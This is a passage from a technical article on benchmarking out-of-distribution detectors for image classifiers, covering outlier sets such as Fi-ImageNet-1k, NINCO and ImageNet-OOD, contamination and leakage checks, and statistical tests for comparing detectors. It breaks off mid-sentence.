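Most outlier sets for ImageNet consist of images from another source. Rozumnyi and colleagues instead looked for outliers in ImageNet's own validation set, which contains labelling mistakes. Annotators in an earlier project, ReImageNet, had re-examined all 50,000 validation images and judged that 2,597 belonged to none of the 1,000 classes. Two new annotators independently examined each of these images. They had a description written by a language model (GPT-5.4), the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and two lists of ImageNet classes that the image might belong to. A third annotator joined them to settle disagreements.

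The annotators kept an image only if they could name the specific thing it showed and saw no object from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. This left 655 images of 522 kinds of thing. Of the images they rejected, 962 showed an ImageNet class, and they could not settle on a label for the other 980. Just over half of the 655 show something closely related to their original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Others show something less closely related, such as a cloudy sky labelled as wool.

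Outliers taken from other datasets may differ from ImageNet photographs in resolution, framing or compression, and a detector can use these differences to separate them without detecting that the object is new. The outliers in Fi-ImageNet-1k went through the same collection process as the in-distribution images, so such differences should help a detector much less. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that some may remain.

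The shared origin is also a drawback, because ImageNet's training images came from the same process and the classifier has probably seen tayras labelled as weasels. If such mistakes are as common there as in the validation set, the 1.2 million training images include about 16,000 of them. A detector that treats a tayra as familiar would then be right about the training data, and some of the 65.0% would reflect bad training labels. The set is also unusually hard, because it contains only images that people once mistook for an ImageNet class. It is a good test of fine distinctions but a poor guide to how often a detector misses new objects in general.

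### What the right labels are worth

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which convert images and phrases into vectors that can be compared directly. Such a model classifies a picture by finding the class name most similar to it. A method called NegLabel turns it into a detector by adding "negative" labels, names of things outside the ID classes. Let $a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$, where $\cos(x,t)$ is the similarity of image $x$ and label $t$. With ID names $t_c$ and negative labels $n_m$, and turned so that higher means more outlying, the score is

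$$s_{\text{negative}}(x) = \frac{\sum_m a(x, n_m)}{\sum_c a(x, t_c) + \sum_m a(x, n_m)}$$

Suppose a picture of a tayra has a similarity of 0.30 to "weasel", 0.32 to "tayra", and much less to every other label. The score is $e^{32}/(e^{30}+e^{32})$, or 0.88. If the list of negative labels lacks "tayra" and the closest label on it has a similarity of 0.27, the score drops to 0.05.

The results therefore depend heavily on the list. One list contained the 5,000 entries of WordNet, a lexical database of English, that were least similar to the ID names. Another came from asking GPT-5.4 for 20 easily confused neighbours of each ImageNet class. The oracle list contained the 522 correct labels of Fi-ImageNet-1k. The table gives the mean FPR@95 over the eight models, in percent. A dash marks a set without a label for every image.

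| Outlier set | WordNet list | GPT-5.4 list | Both lists | The set's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Places | 47.7 | 73.4 | 63.1 | – |
| NINCO | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 74.6 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 13.8 |

With the right labels, the share of outliers accepted on Fi-ImageNet-1k falls from 58.6% to 13.8%. The image vectors thus contain most of the information needed to separate these outliers, but the detectors lack information about which outliers to expect. Part of the gain probably comes from the list having few irrelevant labels, since enlarging the WordNet part of the combined list to 20,000 entries raised the FPR@95 from 58.8% to 62.8%.

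The WordNet list works best on plants and scenes, and the GPT-5.4 list works best on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Choosing a list means guessing what the outliers will be, so testing on only one of these sets would mostly show whether the guess suited it.

### Near and far outliers

Near outliers are usually used to tell good detectors apart, because many detectors do almost equally well on far ones. Near outliers also resemble the mistakes that matter in narrow applications, such as confusing two species. Far outliers are worth including because missing one is harder to excuse, and because a detector that works well on near outliers can be worse on far ones, as the GPT-5.4 list was on plants.

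Zhang and colleagues group the outlier sets for ImageNet by difficulty, but this grouping goes out of date as classifiers improve. Their harder, "near" sets are SSB-hard and NINCO, and their easier, "far" sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The grouping fits ResNet-50, an older network, for which the best FPR@95 in the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues is at least 59.4% on both near sets and at most 44.9% on the far sets. For EVA02-L, however, Textures is harder than NINCO. This is partly because some of the textures belong to ImageNet objects, such as the stripes of a zebra, as Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) found in *In or Out?*, which introduced NINCO.

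Grouping outliers by content avoids the problem. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) has over 3.1 million images in 444 classes, 387 of them foods. The images show small objects in free fall against a blue background, photographed with a prototype industrial sorting machine. One of the dataset's four tasks is to classify 12 types of wheat. For this task, the other 375 food classes are the near outliers, and non-food items such as glass and stones are the far ones. Photographs from public datasets form an "extreme" group, and computer-generated images form another.

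Because the same camera took the ID images and both the near and the far outliers, a detector can't separate them by image source. The groups are still broad. For the wheat task, rye and sweets both count as near, so a single figure for near outliers would average errors an expert might make with errors nobody would make. The extreme group is useful mainly as a check, since a sorting machine wouldn't encounter holiday photographs. Krumpl and colleagues nevertheless report that the 22 detectors they tested did not reliably handle even the far and extreme groups.

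### Semantic and covariate shift

A test of semantic shift should contain new objects that look as if they came from the same source as the ID data. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built such a set from ImageNet-21k, the larger collection from which the 1,000 ImageNet classes come. They removed the ID classes and every broader or narrower category, such as "frozen dessert", which can include the ID class "ice cream". They also removed all living things, whose categories overlap too irregularly, and spent 20 hours choosing classes that a person can tell apart from the ID ones. The resulting set has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

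They then compared nine detectors, each on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for five of the detectors. In the last column, the ID images are sketches of known classes instead of ordinary photographs.

| Score | OpenImage-O against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against photographs | ImageNet-OOD against sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 46.4 |
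| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 39.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 30.7 |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0 | 59.3 | 26.3 |

ViM beats the softmax score by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but does not beat it on ImageNet-OOD, where no detector beats it by as much as 1 point. A possible explanation is in the last column, where every AUROC is below 50%, so the detectors usually rate a sketch of a known object as more outlying than a photograph of a new one. This tendency is stronger in the newer detectors, so some of their advantage on OpenImage-O may come from differences in how the pictures look.

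Yang and colleagues supported this explanation by running detectors on five untrained networks with random weights. No input is familiar to an untrained network, so the AUROC should be about 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred pictures as more outlying than ordinary ones and noisy pictures as less outlying. Testers could run the same check on other outlier sets, where an AUROC far from 50% would show that the set differs from the ID data in low-level appearance.

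Newer detectors can still help on semantic shift. On Fi-ImageNet-1k, which also limits differences in appearance, relative Mahalanobis++ has an AUROC 2.4 points above the softmax score with ResNet-50 and 9.8 points above it with EVA02-L (84.2% against 74.4%). The small gains that Yang and colleagues found may be specific to the networks they used.

Krumpl and colleagues raise a different objection to ImageNet-OOD. Developers often pretrain classifiers such as EVA02-L on ImageNet-21k, so these networks may already have learned from the supposed outliers. The objection is reasonable, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21k did not noticeably favor the outlier classes that overlap with it.

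Altered pictures of known classes (covariate shift) belong in the outlier set if the detector should flag them, and with the ID data if it should not, as in the sketch column. A test that leaves them out can't show how detectors differ on these pictures, which would matter in either case.

### Outliers that a model helped to select

ImageNet-O shows how the selection of outliers can favor some detectors over others. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes its construction, which started from images of ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000 and kept those that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of the usual classes. The 2,000 images are difficult outliers, as intended, but the softmax score rates an image as more familiar when the network is more confident. The selection therefore kept the outliers on which that score, computed with the same ResNet-50, does badly.

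Suppose two detectors each wrongly accept 200 of 1,000 candidate outliers as familiar, including 80 that both accept. Each has an error rate of 20%. If the tester keeps only the 200 outliers that the first detector accepted, its error rate rises to 100%, while the second detector's rises to 40% (80 of 200). The second detector now looks far better, though the two did equally well on the full set of candidates. The more mistakes another detector shares with the first, the more this selection raises its error rate, so the test is also biased against similar networks and other scores based on confidence.

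The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this pattern. Taking the best detector each time, ImageNet-O is the second hardest of the 11 older, uncleaned sets for their ResNet-50 but only the seventh hardest for EVA02-L:

| Outlier set | FPR@95 with ResNet-50 | FPR@95 with EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | 69.2% | 18.0% |
| Places | 64.9% | 25.3% |
| Species | 63.7% | 40.2% |

EVA02-L does better on all three sets, with the largest improvement on ImageNet-O. Better training could explain some of that, and *Natural Adversarial Examples* reports that images selected to fool ResNet-50 also tend to fool other models. Still, it would be unwise to use ImageNet-O as the only evidence that a new detector beats the softmax score.

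### One outlier set or several

A single outlier set is enough if the detector will meet only that kind of outlier. Broader claims need several sets, because detector rankings can change from one set to another. The evidence for this is old and fairly strong. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared the softmax score, ODIN and the Mahalanobis score on 16 pairs of in-distribution data and outliers, with the same network design and no tuning on outliers. By AUROC, no detector beat another on all 16 pairs. ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat softmax on 14, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12.

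The detectors' ranking also depended on the amount of training data. With a tenth of the ID training images, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on only three pairs and softmax on only seven. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few examples. When they tuned ODIN's and Mahalanobis's settings on outliers, Mahalanobis won on 11 pairs with all the training data and six with a tenth of it.

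They also constructed two small datasets of points on a plane that show why neither approach is always better. A linear classifier becomes more confident as a point moves away from the boundary between the classes. In the first dataset, the outliers lie far from the boundary and far from all ID points. The classifier is more confident about them than about the ID data, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 0%, while distance to the nearest training point has an AUROC of 100%. In the second dataset, the outliers lie near the boundary, close to a few stray ID points, and the AUROC is 100% for softmax and 32.5% for distance.

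In later comparisons, too, no detector always comes first. Zhang and colleagues found no single winner among nearly 40 methods, and the best detector for EVA02-L changed from set to set. But the order isn't arbitrary. For each of the eight classifiers, a detector from the Mahalanobis family was the best on Fi-ImageNet-1k or within 2.3 points of the best. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the relative Mahalanobis score was at or near the top on NINCO for most of their classifiers, and Paplhám and colleagues' rankings for near and far outliers were closely correlated. A detector that does well on several varied sets will probably do fairly well on another if the classifier is similar, but its exact rank is much less certain.

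Results for each kind of outlier are more useful than more averages, because users can see which outliers a detector accepts and decide whether those failures matter. NINCO's 5,879 images belong to 64 named classes, and Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the FPR@95 for each class. The detector with the best average in their tests, a Mahalanobis score on a vision transformer (another type of image network), accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, a species easily confused with the ID class "sea lion". It also accepted 84% of donuts, probably because ImageNet has a class for bagels.

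### Synthetic and generated outliers

Natural photographs leave out some inputs that a working camera system will eventually produce, such as a completely black frame. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore made 17 synthetic "unit tests", named after the small checks in software engineering that a program should always pass. Each test consists of 400 simple images, such as plain white ones. A detector fails a test if its FPR@95 is above 10%.

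Detectors that do well on photographs often fail these tests. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed several on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. On a ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet, Mahalanobis accepted every black, white and grey image, while softmax rejected them all. With a pretrained vision transformer, Mahalanobis rejected all of these images, but ViM accepted every white image and none of the black ones, so testing on one plain colour isn't a substitute for testing on the others.

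Averaging the unit-test results with those for photographs would hide failures on the unit tests. A detector that accepts every black frame is dangerous if the lens cap might be left on, even if its average is good, so Bitterwolf and colleagues report the number of failed tests separately. Passing the unit tests is weak evidence that a detector is good in general, since some detectors that did well on them did poorly on NINCO.

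Generated outliers are instead used to find the inputs on which a particular detector does worst. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022) began with an ordinary outlier set and defined ranges of plausible variations on it. One range covers changes to an image's colours, and another covers everything that an image generator trained on the set can produce. They then ran a random search, guided by the detector's scores, for the variants that the detector rated most familiar. The table gives AUROCs in percent for four detectors, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and variations on SVHN's house numbers as the outliers.

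| Detector | Original images | Worst colour changes | Worst generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSI (several scores on features learned without labels) | 99.8 | 99.2 | 89.3 |
| Outlier Exposure | 99.7 | 95.3 | 62.0 |
| SNGP | 99.4 | 89.2 | 48.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 99.3 | 48.4 | 16.9 |

The four detectors have nearly identical AUROCs on the original images, but on the worst generated images their AUROCs range from 16.9% to 89.3%. The Mahalanobis detector's settings were tuned using some of the house numbers, which may have inflated its AUROC on the original images.

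These AUROCs don't predict how often a detector will miss ordinary house numbers, because the search looks for the worst cases. The search also finds different images for each detector, so part of the difference in AUROC could come from how easily it succeeds against each one. The method is most relevant where someone may try to get past the detector. Elsewhere, it can find weaknesses that a fixed set of outliers doesn't cover.

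### Assembling a test for a particular use

Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that nobody can draw a random sample from everything that might turn up in use. But the developers of a particular system can usually name many of these things. For a machine that sorts wheat, they might list rye, damaged grains, stones, glass, and blank frames from a failed lamp. They should collect examples of each with the machine's own camera, because a detector could easily separate pictures from the internet by background alone.

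The developers can then weight the results for each kind of outlier by how often it is likely to occur. If they don't know the proportions, they can find the mix at which the preferred detector changes. For example, ODIN overtakes SNGP when Tiny ImageNet pictures make up 82% of the mix.

Sets that test known weaknesses of the detectors under comparison are worth adding. Plain-coloured images are an obvious choice for ViM and the Mahalanobis score. Outliers on which the classifier is very confident are useful for the softmax score, provided the tester says how they were selected. Altered ID images show how strongly each detector reacts to changes in appearance. Public sets such as NINCO make the results comparable with published ones, but they shouldn't count for more than the outliers the system is likely to receive.

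Developers should reserve some kinds of outlier for choosing thresholds and settings. Zhang and colleagues test on classes of outlier that they haven't used for validation or training. The first version of their benchmark let training and test outliers share classes, which turned part of the test into ordinary classification. The wheat sorter's developers could tune on rye and glass and test on barley and stones.

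## Checking that the outliers are really outliers

If some of the wheat sorter's test photographs of stones also showed wheat, the test would count accepting them as a mistake. Testers often build an outlier set by dropping classes whose names match ID classes from an existing image collection. But a picture may show things its class name doesn't mention, and classes with different names may overlap.

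### Known objects in published outlier sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues looked at 400 random images from each of the outlier sets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as in-distribution if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. They left out unclear images, which made up at most 6.7% of any sample.

| Outlier set | Images showing an ID object |
|---|---|
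| Places (scenes) | 59.5% |
| Species (animals, plants and fungi) | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| IN1k-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| Textures without four overlapping classes | 20.0% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping classes. Places has a "hayfield" class and ImageNet has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species is fungi, most of which fit ImageNet's "mushroom" class. The rest of the contamination is incidental, meaning the picture's own class is new but a known object also appears, such as a plane crossing a sky or a plate beside a table knife.

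Dropping outlier classes that match in-distribution (ID) classes can still leave ID objects in images from the other classes. An earlier team dropped four classes from the Textures dataset, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", because they matched ImageNet classes, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed ID objects.

Even overlapping classes can be hard to find from a list of names. WordNet, which supplies ImageNet's class names, does not place "police dog" above or below any breed, but most pictures in that class show German shepherds. Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a clean and difficult outlier set without looking at the images. A program that could filter the images automatically would already have to solve the detection problem that the set is meant to test.

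For NINCO, they therefore checked every image themselves and removed any in which an ID object was even partly visible. To help them remember the 1,000 classes, they displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions next to each image. They also removed ambiguous images and avoided classes that fit any of an ID class's names. Sumatran orangutans, for example, can't serve as outliers, because ImageNet's class names include "orangutan" as well as the Latin name of the Bornean species.

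This rule is strict, and whether it suits a system depends on the task. One of the contaminated images shows a flying fox, a kind of bat, with oranges in the background. A system meant to name any familiar object can reasonably accept the picture and answer "orange", but that answer is a mistake if the user wants to know what the animal is. NINCO removes such pictures, which avoids having to decide whether accepting them is a mistake. However, the test then has no scenes that mix familiar and unfamiliar objects, which may be common in deployment.

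### Why contamination penalises stronger classifiers

Bitterwolf and colleagues gave the flying fox picture to a vision transformer and to a weaker ResNet-50. The transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, so the softmax score accepted the image and the test recorded an error. The ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the score rejected the image and the test recorded a success, even though the network had failed to recognise anything in the picture.

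If enough images in an outlier set show ID objects, a weaker classifier can get a better score than a stronger one. Suppose half of the images do. A detector on the strong classifier accepts 90% of those images and 10% of the genuine outliers, so its FPR@95 is 50%. A detector on the weak classifier accepts 40% of both, so its FPR@95 is 40%. The second detector looks better, although it misses four times as many genuine outliers.

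Cleaning the sets also changed the gap between detectors on the same network. With a vision transformer, removing the contaminated images from the Species sample lowered the FPR@95 by 25.6 percentage points for the softmax score and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, the reductions were 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had made the Mahalanobis score's advantage look smaller. More than 85% of the Species images that one strong detector appeared to miss contained ID objects.

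It can also make an outlier set seem harder than it is. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested EVA02-L on the 11 full sets and on the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released, again taking the best of 21 detectors each time. The average FPR@95 fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. SSB-easy fell from 30.0% to 7.3%, which moved it from fourth hardest to eighth.

### How much contamination should change the measures

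A simple model gives a rough idea of the damage. Let $c$ be the share of contaminated images in the outlier set, and let $A$ and $F$ be the AUROC and FPR@95 that a detector would get on the genuine outliers alone. Suppose the detector scores the contaminated images exactly like ID data. A contaminated image then outscores a random ID input half the time, and the threshold accepts 95% of contaminated images. Averaging over the two kinds of image gives

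$$\text{observed AUROC} = (1-c)A + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad \text{observed FPR@95} = (1-c)F + 0.95c$$

With the contamination found in Places, $c = 0.595$, a good detector with $A = 0.97$ and $F = 0.10$ would have an observed AUROC of about 0.69 and an observed FPR@95 of about 61%. Even a perfect detector would get only 0.70 and 57%. Under the model, contamination also shrinks every difference in AUROC between detectors by the factor $1-c$, so a real advantage of 3 points would appear as 1.2 points.

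The measured results on Places are much better than this. The best detector for EVA02-L accepted only 25.3% of the full set. Even if every image it accepted was contaminated, that would be only 43% of the contaminated images (25.3/59.5), far below the assumed 95%.

The cleaned samples allow a closer estimate. If a detector accepts a share $r$ of the contaminated images, its observed FPR@95 is $(1-c)F + cr$, which we can solve for $r$. The table gives $r$ for four sets, calculated from the observed FPR@95 and the results of Rozumnyi and colleagues for $F$.

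| Outlier set | FPR@95, cleaned sample | FPR@95 the model predicts for the full set | FPR@95 measured on the full set | Contaminated images accepted ($r$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN1k-OOD | 35.7% | 55% | 48.2% | 75% |
| Textures | 9.7% | 32% | 21.2% | 55% |
| ImageNet-O | 12.3% | 29% | 18.0% | 41% |
| Places | 9.2% | 60% | 25.3% | at most 36% |

The best detector stayed the same after cleaning on the first three sets but changed on Places, so the last figure is only an upper limit. All four estimates are rough because the cleaned samples contain between 153 and 309 images.

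The model probably fails because an image can contain an ID object without resembling ID data. ImageNet's photographs were meant to illustrate a class, while a Places picture may be a wide view with an ID object in one corner. A person following the inspection rule would count this picture as ID, but most of its features come from the rest of the scene. The picture's source may also matter, but it can't be the whole explanation, because IN1k-OOD and ImageNet-O both come from ImageNet-21k and their estimates differ widely.

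Choosing the best of 21 detectors lowers the measured FPR@95 further. On a set where most images show ID objects, the detector with the lowest FPR@95 tends to be one that rejects those images too. NNGuide was best on the full Places set, but Mahalanobis++ was best on the cleaned sample.

The AUROCs suggest that the full Places test also rewards some false alarms. ViM had the highest AUROC on Places both before and after cleaning, at 94.6% and 98.3%. The same calculation gives it an AUROC of about 92% on the contaminated images alone, so it usually rates a scene containing a known object as more outlying than an ImageNet photograph. If the system ought to accept such scenes, these ratings are false alarms, but the full test counts them as correct.

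So the formulas are useful as a warning, but knowing $c$ isn't enough to recover a detector's results on genuine outliers, because $r$ varies from set to set. The tester has to remove the contaminated images and compute the measures again.

### A trained class labelled as an outlier

The fit set can also be contaminated. To get difficult outliers, a tester may pick one of the classes the model was trained on and relabel it as OOD. If that class's training examples stay in the fit set, the detector learns to score the class as familiar, and the test counts those scores as errors.

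Balachandran's July 2026 preprint, *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports a test of an outlier detector on scanned documents. The detector switches off random parts of a network, records how a document's feature vector changes, and computes a Mahalanobis distance from these changes. The supposed outliers were memos, but the network had been trained to recognise memos, and they were still in the fit set. Balachandran then deleted the memos, retrained the network and repeated the test. The table gives average AUROCs over five runs.

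| Score | Memos in the training data and fit set | Memos deleted and network retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Supervised reader | 1.000 | 0.985 |

The detector scored memos as more typical than the ID test documents, so the AUROC fell below the roughly 0.5 expected if the two had scored alike. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which the network had never seen, raised the AUROC to 0.936 without retraining.

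The supervised reader in the last row is an oracle, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both groups. It separated the memos perfectly because the network had learned to tell them from other documents. Balachandran therefore proposes treating it as a warning sign of this kind of leak when the supervised reader has an AUROC of at least 0.95 but the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores both have AUROCs below 0.65.

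To test the rule, Balachandran created 20 leaks using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes, and 32 clean settings. In 20 of the clean settings, the network and the outlier class were the same as in the leaks, but the class was missing from the fit set. The other 12 used outliers from different datasets. The rule found 18 of the 20 leaks and passed 31 of the 32 clean settings.

Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", once on each of two networks. The better of the two detectors still had an AUROC of about 0.76 or 0.78, apparently because cats lie near the edge of the training features. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 network with CIFAR-10 images as outliers. These outliers were hard to detect because CIFAR-100's narrow classes cover much of what CIFAR-10's broad ones contain.

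These rates are less certain than they look because all 52 settings use just four trained networks, so the results aren't independent. Balachandran's 95% interval of 70% to 97% for the share of leaks found doesn't account for this. The supervised reader scored at least 0.94 in every setting, so whether the rule raised the alarm depended almost entirely on whether the detector score was low. In the original memo case, the rule raised the alarm in only two of five runs when applied to ordinary feature vectors.

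Balachandran also applied the rule to 24 standard pairs of ID data and outliers, and the only alarm was the same false one. This is good evidence that the rule seldom gives false alarms, although half the pairs repeat the earlier clean settings. The test can't show how well the rule finds leaks, because none of the pairs is known to have one.

Refitting the detector without the suspect class is a more reliable test, because leaving the class out would change nothing if it had never been in the fit set. In the 20 matched comparisons, the better detector's AUROC ranged from 0.25 to 0.78 before refitting and from 0.81 to 1.00 after. The higher AUROC still isn't a fair estimate for a new class, because the network has learned to recognise this one. To get a fair estimate, the tester has to retrain the network without the class, as Balachandran did with the memos.

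### Traces of image processing

A set that contains only genuine outliers can still be too easy to detect, because its files can differ from the ID images in ways unrelated to what they show. CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide, so testers have to shrink LSUN scenes or ImageNet photographs before using them as outliers. Keeping one pixel in ten leaves jagged edges, while averaging groups of pixels gives smooth ones. If the ID images were resized with a different method, a detector could separate the two sets by their edges. JPEG compression also leaves traces, because it processes a picture in blocks of eight by eight pixels.

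Carefully inspecting the images' content doesn't remove these differences. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, both checked by hand, still take their outliers from outside ImageNet's own collection process. Bitterwolf and colleagues did give the generated images in their synthetic unit tests the sizes and file formats of random ImageNet pictures.

Some detectors may be more sensitive to such traces than others. For example, *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) trains a detector partly by contrasting each picture with altered versions of itself, which could teach it to notice alterations as well as new objects.

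A tester can measure the effect of image processing by putting held-out ID images through the same processing as the outliers and comparing their scores with those of unprocessed ID images. Both groups show the same classes, so the AUROC should be close to 0.5 unless the processing affects the scores. If it is 0.8, the processing alone makes ID images score more like outliers, and it may also explain some of the detector's success on the real outliers.

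Another check is to use a deliberately crude score, such as the average difference between neighbouring pixels. If this score separates the two sets almost perfectly, a high AUROC from a real detector is weak evidence that the detector recognises new objects. But the separation could come from the images' content rather than how the files were made, since a clear sky is smoother than a forest in any file. The untrained networks that Yang and colleagues used can't distinguish these two causes either.

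The best remedy is to go back to the original files and use the same cropping, resizing method, colour conversion and compression for both sets. Saving everything in one format at the end isn't enough. PNG stores pixels exactly, so a PNG made from a JPEG keeps the JPEG's block edges.

### Outliers the network met in pretraining

Krumpl and colleagues object that pretrained networks may already have seen the outliers in ImageNet-OOD, and this objection applies to other sets too. Bitterwolf and colleagues recount an earlier suggestion that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 so well partly because most CIFAR-100 classes have a counterpart in the pretraining data.

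Pretraining is associated with better detection. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR@95 of 27.5% with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k and 60.0% with one trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But pretraining also raised the network's accuracy on the ID classes from 81.1% to 86.0%, so better features could explain the gain even if the network saw none of the outliers in pretraining.

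To separate the two explanations, one can compare the gain on outlier classes that appear in the pretraining data with the gain on those that don't. If exposure explains the gain, it should be larger on the first group. Comparing only the pretrained network's error rates on the two groups would be misleading, because one group may be harder for every network. Bitterwolf and colleagues found quite different results for the two groups even with some networks that had no pretraining, but they saw no substantial difference in the gain between the groups.

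NINCO's Galápagos fur seals show that exposure to a class in pretraining doesn't guarantee that a detector will flag it as an outlier. A vision transformer trained to name the ImageNet-21k classes labelled 92% of these images "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion". Yet the Mahalanobis detector on a pretrained transformer accepted almost all of them as in-distribution. The network was able to learn the distinction, but the detector only measures distance to the 1,000 in-distribution classes, which don't include fur seals.

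This evidence concerns one benchmark and one pretraining collection, so it doesn't rule out exposure elsewhere. If the deployed system uses the same pretrained network, any benefit from exposure will carry over to the kinds of outlier in the pretraining data. But the test would overstate how well the system detects things that are missing from both the pretraining data and the label list. Testers should name the pretraining data and, where they can, report separate results for outliers of kinds that appear in it and outliers of kinds that don't.

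### An audit procedure

The checks below start with the cheapest.

1. **Compare the lists.** Write down what counts as an outlier, including what to do with known objects in the background. Then compare the outlier classes and files with the training data, the fit set and, if possible, the pretraining data. This catches a relabelled class like the memos without any statistics.

2. **Inspect a random sample.** With 400 images, an estimate near 60% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points. If none of the 400 shows an ID object, the true share is probably below 0.75%. With 100 clean images, the corresponding limit is about 3%.

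3. **Look at the most confident "misses".** For each detector, view the outliers that it rates as most familiar, because contaminated images tend to collect there. Use them to decide whether the set needs cleaning, but don't remove only the ones that a single detector reveals. That would favor the detector, just as ImageNet-O's selection works against the softmax score. It is fairer to inspect the whole set, or at least every image that any of the detectors accepts.

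4. **Equalise the image processing.** Prepare both sets from the original files in the same way, then check that processed and untouched ID images get similar scores.

5. **Investigate any AUROC below 0.5.** If every outlier set gives a low value, the likely cause is a score with the wrong sign. If only one does, check whether its class is in the fit set and refit the detector without it. If the AUROC stays low, the outliers may be simpler than the ID data, which can reverse the scores of generative models, or someone may have selected them because a similar detector failed on them. An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't rule out a leak, since the leaked cats still reached 0.78.

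## Deciding whether one detector is better than another

Even on a clean outlier set, one detector can beat another by luck. The winner might have been different with other test images, other classes of outlier, another training run of the classifier or another choice of outlier sets. An error bar is useful only if readers know which of these sources of variation it covers.

### Chance in the test images

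At a fixed threshold, a detector either accepts an outlier or rejects it. If it accepts a share $p$ of $n$ outliers, the standard error of FPR@95 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error is largest when $p$ is one half, so Rozumnyi and colleagues calculate that it is at most 1.95 percentage points with 655 outliers. For their 65.0% result with EVA02-L, it is 1.86 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 61.4% to 68.6%.

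They checked the formula by drawing 1,000 random subsets of 655 images from each of 14 larger outlier sets. After a correction for the finite size of each set, the spread of the results matched the formula to within 0.10 points. The 21 detectors usually ranked in much the same order on a subset as on the full set, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.95. The order at the top is less certain because, on Fi-ImageNet-1k, the two best detectors for each of the eight classifiers are at most 2.8 points apart.

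The formula leaves out sampling error in the threshold, which is reasonable with 48,365 ID images but not with 1,000. For the two normal curves with an AUROC of 0.921, FPR@95 is 36%, and the formula gives a standard error of 1.5 points with 1,000 outliers. If the threshold is set from 1,000 ID scores, the standard error rises to 2.9 points. The outlier curve is 3.6 times as high as the ID curve at that threshold, so a small error in the share of ID inputs accepted causes an error about 3.6 times as large in the share of outliers accepted.

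For the AUROC, written $A$, Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula in 1982:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A) + (n_{\text{out}}-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_{\text{ID}}-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_{\text{out}}\, n_{\text{ID}}}$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random outliers both score above one random ID input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random outlier scores above two random ID inputs. Hanley and McNeil approximate them by $A/(2-A)$ and $2A^2/(1+A)$. With an AUROC of 0.92, 1,000 ID inputs and 1,000 outliers, $Q_1$ is 0.852, $Q_2$ is 0.882 and the standard error is about 0.006. The smaller group limits the precision. With 655 outliers, 48,365 ID images and an AUROC of 0.842, the standard error is about 0.010, and more ID images would hardly reduce it.

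### Comparing two detectors on the same inputs

These standard errors apply to one detector at a time. Two detectors scored on the same images tend to find the same images difficult, so much of the luck cancels when we subtract one result from the other. A test of the difference should take this into account. Suppose detectors A and B, with fixed thresholds, give these results on 1,000 outliers:

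| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 250 | 50 |
| A rejects | 20 | 680 |

On the same 1,000 outlier images, detector A accepts 30% and detector B accepts 27%. The detectors agree on 930 of the images, so the difference comes entirely from the other 70. The paired standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{70 - 30^2/1000}/1000$, or 0.8 points, which gives a 95% interval from 1.4 to 4.6 points in B's favor. If the two results had come from separate sets of 1,000 images, the standard error would be 2.0 points, and the same difference would be weak evidence. The detectors' separate 95% intervals, 27.2% to 32.8% and 24.2% to 29.8%, overlap, so checking only for overlap would miss the difference.

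DeLong's test does the same for AUROC. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness for Skin Cancer* — 

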